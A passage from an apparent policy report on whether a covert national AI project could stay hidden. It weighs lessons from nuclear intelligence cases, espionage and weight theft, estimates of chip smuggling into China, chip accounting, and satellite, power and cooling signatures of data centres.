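| Manhattan Project | Soviet Union | August 1942 | Autumn 1941 | Between 1942 and 1944 | August 1945 | Spies in Britain, then at the American sites |
| Natanz | US | 2001 | Late 2001 | Mid-2002 | August 2002 | Satellite images and purchases |
| Fordow | US, Britain and France | 2002–2004, resumed 2006 | Several years before 2009 | Early 2009 | September 2009 | Several, including satellite images |
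| Al Kibar | Israel and the US | About 2001 | 2005 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | Photographs from inside |

In every case, a rival was convinced before the public had reliable information. The gap was a few months for Natanz, more than six months for Fordow and about a year for Al Kibar, Syria's reactor. British intelligence learned the truth about Biopreparat nearly three years before Russia admitted it. Dates of public disclosure alone therefore overstate how well states hide projects, though not always by much. Al Kibar took seven years to become public, and rivals had no confident assessment of it for the first six.

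The wait between suspicion and certainty was often longer, lasting about two years for Al Kibar and perhaps as long for Fordow. Part of the reason is that one source is rarely enough, and finding several independent sources on one building can take years. In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, a flagged site had less than a 2 per cent chance of being the covert one. A second, independent source of the same accuracy pointing to that site would raise the chance to about 24 per cent, and a third would raise it to about 85 per cent.

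A government that is convinced a secret project exists may stay silent to protect an agent or a broken code. The US, for example, did not use decoded Soviet telegrams in court against atomic spies, because it did not want Moscow to know it could read them. A government may also stay silent while it gathers more evidence, negotiates privately or prepares an attack.

These four cases probably make intelligence services look better at finding secret projects than they are, since nobody can list the projects that every service missed. Services have also been badly wrong about programmes they knew existed. American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but in July 1949 it estimated that the first one would most likely be ready in 1953, and the Soviets tested one the following month. Services can also conclude that a country has weapons it doesn't have, as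 they did with Iraq before the 2003 war.

American analysts found Fordow partly because they were already searching Iran for a second plant. A smaller country with no record of frontier AI work might attract much less attention.

### When a spy can take the project home

Even with the American design, the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to produce plutonium and test a bomb. A spy in an AI project could deliver something closer to the finished product. Model weights may fill several terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers. A rival with enough chips could run the stolen model almost at once.

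A rival that can keep copying a covert project's models has another reason to keep quiet, because exposing the project would end its access to valuable research. The public might then take much longer to learn about the project than it did to learn about Fordow or Al Kibar. The project's owner would also unknowingly lose much of the advantage it was trying to gain.

A spy needs far less information to reveal a covert AI project than to help another country copy its research. The project's location, its purpose and some proof might be enough. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a spy can easily pass on a simple, abstract insight, but not a good researcher's judgement about which experiments to try. It also argues that spying would matter less if progress depends mainly on using more compute.

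Hacking is the cheapest way to get such information if the project's computers are connected to the internet. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system that is online. The study's highest level of protection, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable state hacking groups, which can have more than 1,000 staff. According to AI Frontiers, such protection might involve guarded buildings, computers with no outside connection, and checks on every component for hidden flaws.

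A covert project could isolate its computers more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic could, because it would have no customers. But the people running it would still need to order equipment, pay staff and report to officials. If they used ordinary phones and computers, hackers could discover the project without breaking into the computers that hold its models. Israel reportedly got its photographs of the Al Kibar reactor by hacking an official's computer in a foreign city.

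AI is also making hackers more capable. The Institute for Progress estimates that the hacking abilities of AI systems double roughly every five months. Defenders can use the same systems to find and fix weaknesses, so it is unclear whether covert projects will become easier or harder to penetrate. Small, disciplined projects may benefit most because they have fewer machines to defend.

### Human spies in an age of AI

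If isolation keeps hackers out, a rival will have to rely more on people. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human spies more important. The article appeared in March 2026 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*.

Mulligan argues that as AI makes it cheaper to collect and analyse satellite images and intercepted messages, more countries will do it well, so a good human source will offer a bigger advantage over rivals. Mulligan adds that such a source could provide information that machines cannot get, including leaders' intentions and data on isolated computers.

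AI will also make deception easier. Mulligan imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of interest to spies. Eavesdroppers could record every call without knowing which were real, but an agent inside the government might know. A state hiding an AI project could similarly fill its networks with convincing fake records of an ordinary cloud-computing business.

AI may make electronic communication less trustworthy by helping attackers break into it or impersonate its users. Spies and their handlers could return to old methods, such as leaving messages in agreed hiding places.

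But AI will also help governments catch spies. Cameras with facial recognition can follow a suspected intelligence officer around a city and identify everyone the officer meets, which used to take teams of people. Mulligan expects spies to need better cover and have much less room for error. Dishonest agents could also use AI to invent plausible reports and supporting documents, which would make a true report of a covert project harder to believe.

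Mulligan is writing about the relative value of human sources and accepts that there may be fewer of them, which makes the argument a weaker reason to expect discovery. If AI made each spy twice as valuable but left a rival with a quarter as many, the rival would be less likely to find a covert project. A project that used AI agents in place of researchers would leave even fewer people to recruit.

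However, the people who remained might be easier to persuade. Mulligan notes that many people who work on AI worry about where it is leading, and that some care more about the risk to humanity than about which country wins. Theodore Hall explained his spying similarly, writing that "an American monopoly was dangerous and should be prevented". A researcher on a secret superintelligence project could easily reach the same conclusion about any government's monopoly.

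Vetting would catch some of these people, but it would also lose the project talent. The Manhattan Project could not be choosy about scientists, and some of its best scientists were spies. Background checks for an equivalent AI project could take months or years. According to AI Frontiers, the US probably could not complete them for a large fraction of the people it would want, partly because nearly half of top AI researchers, by some measures, come from China.

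### Proposals to monitor AI compute

In its 2026 recommendations, the Institute for Progress urges American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute that don't rely on cooperation from the country being monitored. The agencies would find out where foreign competitors have large numbers of chips and what those chips are used for, much as they already track nuclear material that could go into weapons.

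Foreign intelligence agencies would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. The Institute for Progress argues that this work would be needed because devices that check how a data centre uses its chips cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. It adds that governments may want an agreement before such devices are ready. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world are working on the technology. Without the devices, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

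Another recommendation is to spy on Chinese AI development more broadly, targeting regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, chip companies and the firms that run laboratories' computer systems. Officers from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI would work in one organisation with shared computer systems, and analysts would see the raw intelligence instead of waiting for each agency's summaries. The agencies would also hire outside AI specialists.

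This should help with a problem Mulligan describes: an intelligence officer may hear something important about AI and fail to recognise it. Soviet officers in New York had this problem in 1941, when they forwarded the story about a powerful explosive without understanding it. Mulligan would give every CIA case officer basic training in AI and have specialists at headquarters help with the details.

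Most of the plan's targets are organisations that the US already knows about, so it could miss a military project with its own staff, which might have little contact with China's regulators or leading laboratories. Such a project would find it harder to avoid the chip companies. Iran's secret plant at Natanz had guards and an official cover story, but Iran still had to buy equipment for it, and American analysts used those purchases to work out what Iran was building.

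## Would buying the chips give it away?

A covert AI project would leave a trail of purchases, as the plant at Natanz did. Past nuclear smuggling and the current trade in banned AI chips give some idea of how long a buyer can avoid notice.

### Libya and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, ran the smuggling network that supplied Iran. In 1997 the network began supplying Libya too. The first deliveries included 20 complete centrifuges and parts for about 200 more. Libya later ordered 10,000 of a better model. Khan's associates had the parts made in several countries, and a Malaysian factory that produced many of them said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

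By April 2000 British intelligence had signs that Khan was supplying a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya, according to a 2004 inquiry led by Robin Butler, a former head of the British civil service. The British and American governments watched the network for three more years, partly to learn how far it reached. In October 2003 they arranged for a German ship, the BBC China, to divert to an Italian port, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Libya publicly gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December.

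Libya had bought equipment for about six years before the seizure, and for about three before Britain suspected it. The purchases alone may not have given the program away, because American intelligence had reportedly recruited Urs Tinner, the network member who supervised production at the Malaysian factory. The search of the ship missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004. Even so, the discovery came early enough, because Libya still had no working enrichment plant.

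AI chips are in some ways easier to buy discreetly than centrifuges, because companies in most countries can buy them legally and for ordinary reasons, while a centrifuge rotor has few uses outside uranium enrichment. But every buyer of advanced chips depends, at least indirectly, on the same few manufacturers, whereas Khan could order centrifuge parts from any good metal workshop.

### How many chips have reached China unnoticed

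The US has restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have moved large numbers of them anyway, so this trade is the best current test of whether a covert project could get its hardware undetected. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, more than twice the largest share that the AI Futures Project expects China could divert in the year before a deal.

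Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips from both ends. At the export end, its researchers added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. At the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of traders selling banned chips by the number of chips each was likely to sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who had arranged their own imports.

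| Method | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is probably too narrow. Averaging two uncertain figures reduces the uncertainty only if their errors are at least partly independent, and both methods rely on some of the same journalism.

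The direct evidence consists of allegations that add up to about 282,000 H100e, less than half of the median estimate. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and about 111,000 H100e that may never have reached China. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court.

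The rest of the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling investigators find. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If the true figure is a quarter, then for every 100,000 diverted H100e that investigators have found, there are another 300,000 that they haven't. At 10 per cent, the hidden number is 900,000, and at 80 per cent it is 25,000.

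Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the think tank's method. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, so another discovery could easily change the estimate again.

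Epoch AI's guess also implies a rough discovery rate for purchases. When Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, the smuggled chips had been in circulation for about a year on average. If a quarter had been discovered by then, the rate was about 0.3 a year. The wider range of guesses gives rates from 0.1 to 1.6 a year.

A frontier-scale project would have to take this risk many times. A secret copy of Colossus 2 would need about ten times as many H100e as prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme diverted, and the chips would cost roughly $26 billion before any smugglers' markup. If the owner bought them in ten batches, each about the size of the Supermicro diversion, and outsiders had an independent one-in-four chance of noticing each batch, they would have a 94 per cent chance of noticing at least one. But they might well take it for ordinary smuggling, since they couldn't tell from a single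 batch that the other nine were going to the same place.

### How long the shipments went unnoticed

Trade records can expose smuggling routes, though usually well after the chips have moved. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for C4ADS, draws on Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts that went through little-known companies. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

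These are tiny quantities. The 50 shipments would have contained fewer than 500 chips in total at the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip. Kondi counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, and says the findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings are better evidence of the routes smugglers use than of how many chips they carry.

The Megaspeed case is much larger and still unresolved. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. The US Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an inquiry in 2024, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (US Department of Justice, 2026). *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid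 Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025, over possible false declarations about server purchases. In June 2025 American agents visited the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia stopped selling to it.

The public learned of the suspicions from The New York Times in October 2025. Within days, a US senator asked for an investigation, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025). He was apparently unaware that one had been under way for a year or more. The government didn't confirm the investigation until November 2026. By then, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), a scandal had broken over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China.

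Nobody has publicly established whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

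In the nuclear cases, rival governments were convinced before the public heard anything. The Megaspeed case became public first, and there may never be a confident assessment of it. The case began with a good lead and involved a known company, a cooperative local police force and a manufacturer with sales records. If investigators cannot settle the case after two years, they would have an even harder time with a state that refused to let them into its warehouses.

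| Case | Shipments | Public exposure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan network and Libya | 1997 to 2003 | December 2003 | Over 6 years from the first delivery |
| Megaspeed (alleged) | From 2023 | October 2025 | About 2 to 3 years from the first imports |
| Supermicro (alleged) | April to May 2025, for the best-documented part | March 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
| Purchases by Chinese universities | July 2025 to January 2026 | September 2026 | 8 to 14 months |
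| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | September 2026 | 9 months to over 3 years |

All of these lags come from cases that somebody eventually noticed, so the typical smuggled chip has probably stayed hidden for longer.

### Renting instead of buying

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2024 estimate for the Center for a New American Security, thinks that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI compute. In ChinaTalk's figures from earlier in 2026, the share is about 52 per cent, and most of that is rented. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100e in foreign data centres, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips.

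Renting chips is generally legal if neither their owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, rented servers in Southeast Asia to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A covert project could do the same through a front company and never import a chip. But the chips' owner could see how much compute the project used and might be able to cut off its access, so a government would probably not want to rely on rented chips for its most sensitive work.

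Outsiders know even less about rented chips than about smuggled ones. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. In November 2026 the US began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to control Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

Grunewald also cites two people who know the former Megaspeed executive and claim that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald gives no dates for those shipments, so they are little help in estimating how long smuggling stays hidden. They may also overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

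### Chip traces in published models

A finished model can show what hardware its developer used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* led to reports in November 2026 that leading Chinese developers had used banned Nvidia Blackwell chips. The analysis, by Will DePue, covers models whose weights anyone can download.

At the start of training, a developer fills the model with random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. The numbers depend on the seed and on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 cores available, depending on the version. The method relies on faint traces of the original numbers that survive training. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for ones that reproduced these traces.

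Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released from April 2026 onwards matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched its older Hopper generation. The strongest evidence for each of the six ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, compared with a best match of about 8 expected from chance alone. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

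This is strong evidence that the companies had access to Blackwell chips, though it directly shows only which chips they used to start the models. It does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, since the companies could have rented them abroad. DePue estimates that each training run needed only 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the largest of these clusters would have had roughly 7,500 H100e.

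The first two of these models had been public for about seven months before the analysis appeared. American officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were using Blackwell chips, but had not published technical evidence. A covert project would not release its models, so outsiders could use this method only if they stole the weights. An intelligence service that stole them would already know about the project, but it could learn which chips to look for in the supply chain.

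### Why smugglers are an imperfect guide to a secret project

Smugglers are easier to find than a government buying for itself, because they want customers. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, and traders advertise them openly. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the Chinese end depends on this visibility. A military buyer would have no reason to advertise and could order its suppliers to keep quiet.

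Enforcement has also been weak, so past smuggling may make chip purchases look harder to detect than they would be under a serious agreement. The Justice Department counts six investigations of chip smuggling under the current administration, with 17 defendants. In 2025 officials identified dozens of Chinese companies as security risks for selling restricted chips to universities, but did not add them to the government's trade blacklist, according to the Miami Herald. The Treasury secretary has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. Singapore says it asked for American help in September 2025 and received little, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

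Grunewald notes that a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, in a country whose data centres have a total capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. Anyone who compared the sales with that data centre capacity would have had good reason to ask where the servers were going. Grunewald finds that in most cases, as in this one, a little-known company orders far more chips than its business could use and gets them anyway.

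Investigators could detect every missing chip and still not find a secret project. The 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips went to many buyers, most of them probably companies that wanted to train or run ordinary commercial models. An investigator who learned that 50,000 chips had disappeared from a Malaysian warehouse would not know whether they were in one secret hall or in 200 university computer rooms. Missing chips therefore usually justify suspicion, and only rarely a confident assessment.

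### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Chip accounting would not depend on a smuggler making a mistake. At any point, the number of missing chips would be

chips made − chips known to have failed − chips found in declared data centres

Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. If a factory made 1,000,000 chips in a year, 30,000 of them failed, and inspectors found 960,000 in data centres, they would have to look for the other 10,000. But if their count could be wrong by 1 per cent, they could not tell whether those chips had been stolen or miscounted.

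Because so few factories make the chips, inspectors could also check each factory's records against those of its suppliers. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips contains eight stacks of fast memory from another company, so a factory that secretly made 10,000 extra chips would need 80,000 extra stacks. The factory could try to pass off good chips as defective, so inspectors would want to see any chips it reported as defective destroyed.

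Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory, because they pass through many server makers, resellers and cloud companies. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI to use its software that checks chips' location and identity, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software currently monitors a little over 100,000 chips, a very small share of those in use.

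The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of checking where exported chips are. The options include inspections, statements from the owner and signals from the chips. A chip could, for example, answer a message from a server whose location is known. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The American chip industry's trade association has called the proposed tracking "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

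The bill would leave gaps even if the technology worked. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for, and gives the government up to a year to impose the first requirements. A covert project would also keep its chips disconnected from the internet, so the manufacturer would know from the lack of contact that they were missing, but not where they had gone.

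### Chips that never enter the accounts

China's own chip production is the largest gap. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100e, most of it from Huawei, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The width of that range exceeds the 500,000 H100e in Plan A's entire covert project. ChinaTalk considers this estimate more reliable than those for smuggled or rented chips because it comes largely from companies' own reports. But a government could tell those companies to stop publishing, or to leave out chips they made for the army.

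Buying domestic chips also avoids most of the points at which smugglers get caught, because the chips don't cross a border and no foreign manufacturer knows who bought them. If China kept inspectors out of its factories, rivals could try to estimate its chip production from the machines and materials it imports, but this will become harder as China learns to make its own. A covert American project would have a similar advantage, since it could buy Nvidia's chips without breaking export rules.

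Chips sold before an agreement are a more temporary problem. Inspectors would have to reconstruct years of sales from company records, and smugglers falsified many of the most important records. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is already higher than 500,000 H100e, Scher's upper guess for the number inspectors might fail to find. Many of these chips belong to ordinary companies that might declare them if the government promised not to punish anyone. The government could also quietly buy or seize some for a secret project, and the false records would then help hide the project.

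Those smuggled chips matter less as production grows. The 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025 would be 0.3 per cent of the 200 million that the AI Futures Project expects the world to have at the start of 2029, even if none had failed by then. To stay near the frontier, the owner would have to keep buying newer chips, and each purchase would give investigators another chance to notice.

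## Would the buildings and the power use give it away?

Even chips that appear in no one's records need electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that must be removed from the building. The owner of a covert project can falsify a sales record but still needs a large power supply and cooling system to run 100,000 chips. Outsiders can often observe both, but it is harder to distinguish such a site from others that use a lot of power.

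### How much power a hidden project needs

The computing hardware at Colossus 2 uses 0.84 kilowatts per H100e, according to Epoch AI's figures. Across the 99 data centres on Epoch's map, cooling and other overheads add about 30 per cent, which brings the total to 1.1 kilowatts, roughly what an average American home uses. Huawei's chips are less efficient, and the same calculation for Horinger gives 2.7 kilowatts.

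| Compute (H100e) | Power with chips like Colossus 2's | Power with chips like Horinger's | What else uses or produces about as much as the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 MW | 27 MW | A mid-sized factory, or a town with 10,000 homes |
| 100,000 | 110 MW | 270 MW | A steelworks with a large electric furnace, or 100,000 homes |
| 500,000 | 550 MW | 1,400 MW | A large aluminium smelter, or half of a big nuclear reactor's output |
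| 1,500,000 | 1,650 MW | 4,100 MW | One of the world's largest aluminium smelters, or most of the output of a two-reactor power station |

The bottom row is Plan A's median estimate of the stock of chips China could divert. If those chips were Huawei's, they would need more than a third as much power as New York City uses at peak demand. These figures are capacities, and large data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average.

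The power needed for a given amount of computing will fall as chips improve. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.6 times a year, 500,000 H100e of brand-new chips would need only about 130 MW in three years. If a project used chips it had set aside before an agreement, its power needs would not fall.

Heat is harder to disguise than floor space. A building with 10,000 H100e gives off about 5 kilowatts per square metre, roughly five times the strength of midday sunlight. To get rid of all its heat by evaporation, a site with 100,000 H100e would need about 4,000 tonnes of water a day, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool one and a half times. Air cooling avoids most of the water use, but takes more electricity and many more fans.

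### What each stage of construction reveals

Satellites can follow a large data centre from the start of construction, but the early pictures are ambiguous. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) traced the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2024 the site was two fenced yards with some storage units, and nothing about it suggested computing. The developer, Khazna, announced the project that October. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from the same month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. The pictures showed progress more accurately than the company's statements did, but analysts knew what the building was for only because Khazna had told them.

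Before the roof goes on, pictures of the foundations may also show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install. Pictures taken a few months later will show only a large flat roof.

A site's power connection is better evidence of its size than of its purpose. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, FAS found three substations. One was about as big as a neighbouring substation that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, so it probably supplied about the same amount, and the utility's plans confirmed this. But a steelworks could have an identical substation. In China, the equipment is also often inside a plain rectangular building.

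An owner who generates power on site avoids the grid, but the generators can be seen from the air. In April 2025, photographs from a hired aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis site, where the developer had been seeking permits for 15. Local people complained, and the developer began to remove the extra turbines.

Cooling equipment is the most informative sign. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together set an AI data centre apart from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, measure their fans, and then estimate the power of the computers inside:

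computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value where it could compare them with other evidence. Errors can be larger if analysts mistake one kind of cooling for another. Epoch AI once got 1,500 MW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that was far too small to use that much.

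It is less clear that cooling can distinguish AI data centres from others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to tell the two apart, but evidence from Horinger suggests that they sometimes can. Huawei began clearing land for three zones there on the same day in October 2023, and only two later had as much cooling as AI chips need. AI chips produce more heat per square metre than ordinary servers, so unusually heavy cooling for a building's size is a useful clue.

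Amazon's standard data centre is an exception because it has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10,000 H100e depends on visible cooling, so analysts could miss some buildings above that size even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI's analysts expect this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

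| Stage | What outsiders can observe | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Bare earth, fences and new roads | Any large construction project |
| Foundations and frame | Size of the halls, sometimes the planned rows of racks | Possibly a data centre |
| Power connection | Substations, power lines or gas turbines | A large industrial user |
| Cooling and backup power | Rows of chillers or cooling towers, and generators | A data centre, probably for AI if the cooling is heavy for the floor area |
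| Operation | Steady heat, moving fans and water vapour | A working facility, but not necessarily a data centre |
| Grid records | The same high demand day and night | A data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that never stops |

### Heat and electricity once the site is running

A finished building changes little from month to month, so analysts look for small signs that it is in use. Epoch AI dated the start of operations in the first building at Horinger to June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began. It based this on the building being complete and on coloured smears that moving fan blades had left in a satellite picture. Later pictures showed water vapour above some cooling towers and cars parked outside a second building.

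Infrared cameras could make data centres easier to identify. Data centres run and cool their chips around the clock, so their temperature may stay within a narrow range while other buildings warm up and cool down. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that takes infrared images with pixels 3.5 metres across. A 2,000-square-metre building would fill about 160 of those pixels, enough to distinguish it from its neighbours.

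Heat would still not identify an AI project. Blast furnaces and cement kilns also run hot day and night, and DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu wants to sell its pictures for monitoring those too. The company hopes a future group of satellites will photograph the same place up to 20 times a day. That would help analysts tell a steady load from one that follows factory shifts, but not a data centre that trains AI from one that stores video.

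Grid records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre's demand is high and flat, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories have flat demand too. A site with 100 H100e would not stand out among millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power.

Investigators also need the records of individual customers, because a secret project would barely change the national total. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 1,100 gigawatts. Even 1.5 million H100e on Huawei chips would add less than half a per cent to that. A foreign government could get customer records only if the utility cooperated or a spy or hacker took them. Inspectors working under an agreement could demand them, and would find it very hard to overlook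 a 500 MW customer whose business nobody could explain.

### What satellites found and what they missed

Governments have watched each other from orbit since the 1960s, and their successes and failures help to show which sites give themselves away.

In August 1977 the Soviet government told the United States that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear bomb in the Kalahari desert. Soviet satellites had photographed the site, where engineers had drilled two deep shafts. American pictures confirmed the report within days, and South Africa abandoned the site after several governments put pressure on it. But it went on to build six bombs, assembling them in an inconspicuous building on the grounds of a vehicle-testing centre near Pretoria. Its president did not announce this until 1993.

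American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in the summer of 1983, apparently several years after work began. Analysts recognised it because it looked like radars they already knew. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, and this one was deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989, so the argument went on for six years.

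More recently, independent researchers have found military sites without a government's help. In June 2021 analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California identified about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. Work there had begun more than a year earlier, in early 2020. Researchers at FAS found a second field the next month, and an analyst at the US Air Force's university found a third in August. China had placed large inflatable domes over the holes. The domes hid the details of the work but made the fields easier to recognise, because analysts had seen similar ones at a missile training site.

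Hans Kristensen, who helped find the second silo field, also uses budget documents, treaty data and freedom-of-information requests, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. The American military's response suggested it already knew about the silos.

The clearest failure of detection was in North Korea. In November 2010, officials at the Yongbyon nuclear complex showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern hall with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. They told him they had started building it in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled international inspectors. American intelligence had long suspected an enrichment programme, and Yongbyon was one of the most closely watched places in the world. But the centrifuges were in a building previously used to make reactor fuel, and the main change visible from above was a new blue roof.

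Once outsiders knew what was under that roof, satellite images became useful again. In 2013 analysts used them to see that North Korea had doubled the length of the building. More generally, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, says that signs of nuclear weapons work vary so much between sites, and owners disguise them so often, that no automatic method can recognise them reliably.

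An AI data centre's power use would make it easier to find than the Yongbyon hall, because 2,000 centrifuges probably use well under a megawatt and 10,000 H100e need at least 11. Putting the chips in an old factory would hide the construction but not the extra power or cooling. The data centre's purpose would be harder to recognise, however. Test shafts, missile silos and giant radars have few innocent uses, so finding one nearly settles what it is. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China alone had 633 large data centres in 2023, and most of them presumably do what their owners say. Satellites could photograph a covert data centre without anyone realising that it was covert, much as analysts had pictures of Fordow and Al Kibar before they were sure what the sites were for.

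### How much of the world's AI compute analysts have located

Epoch AI's map is the best public test of how much this kind of search can find. Its analysts found most of the sites by following up on tips. For example, after The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the analysts searched satellite images of one county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts found some other sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio.

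In November 2025 the map covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent, so the share still missing from the map is uncertain. Sites below 100 MW could account for much of it.

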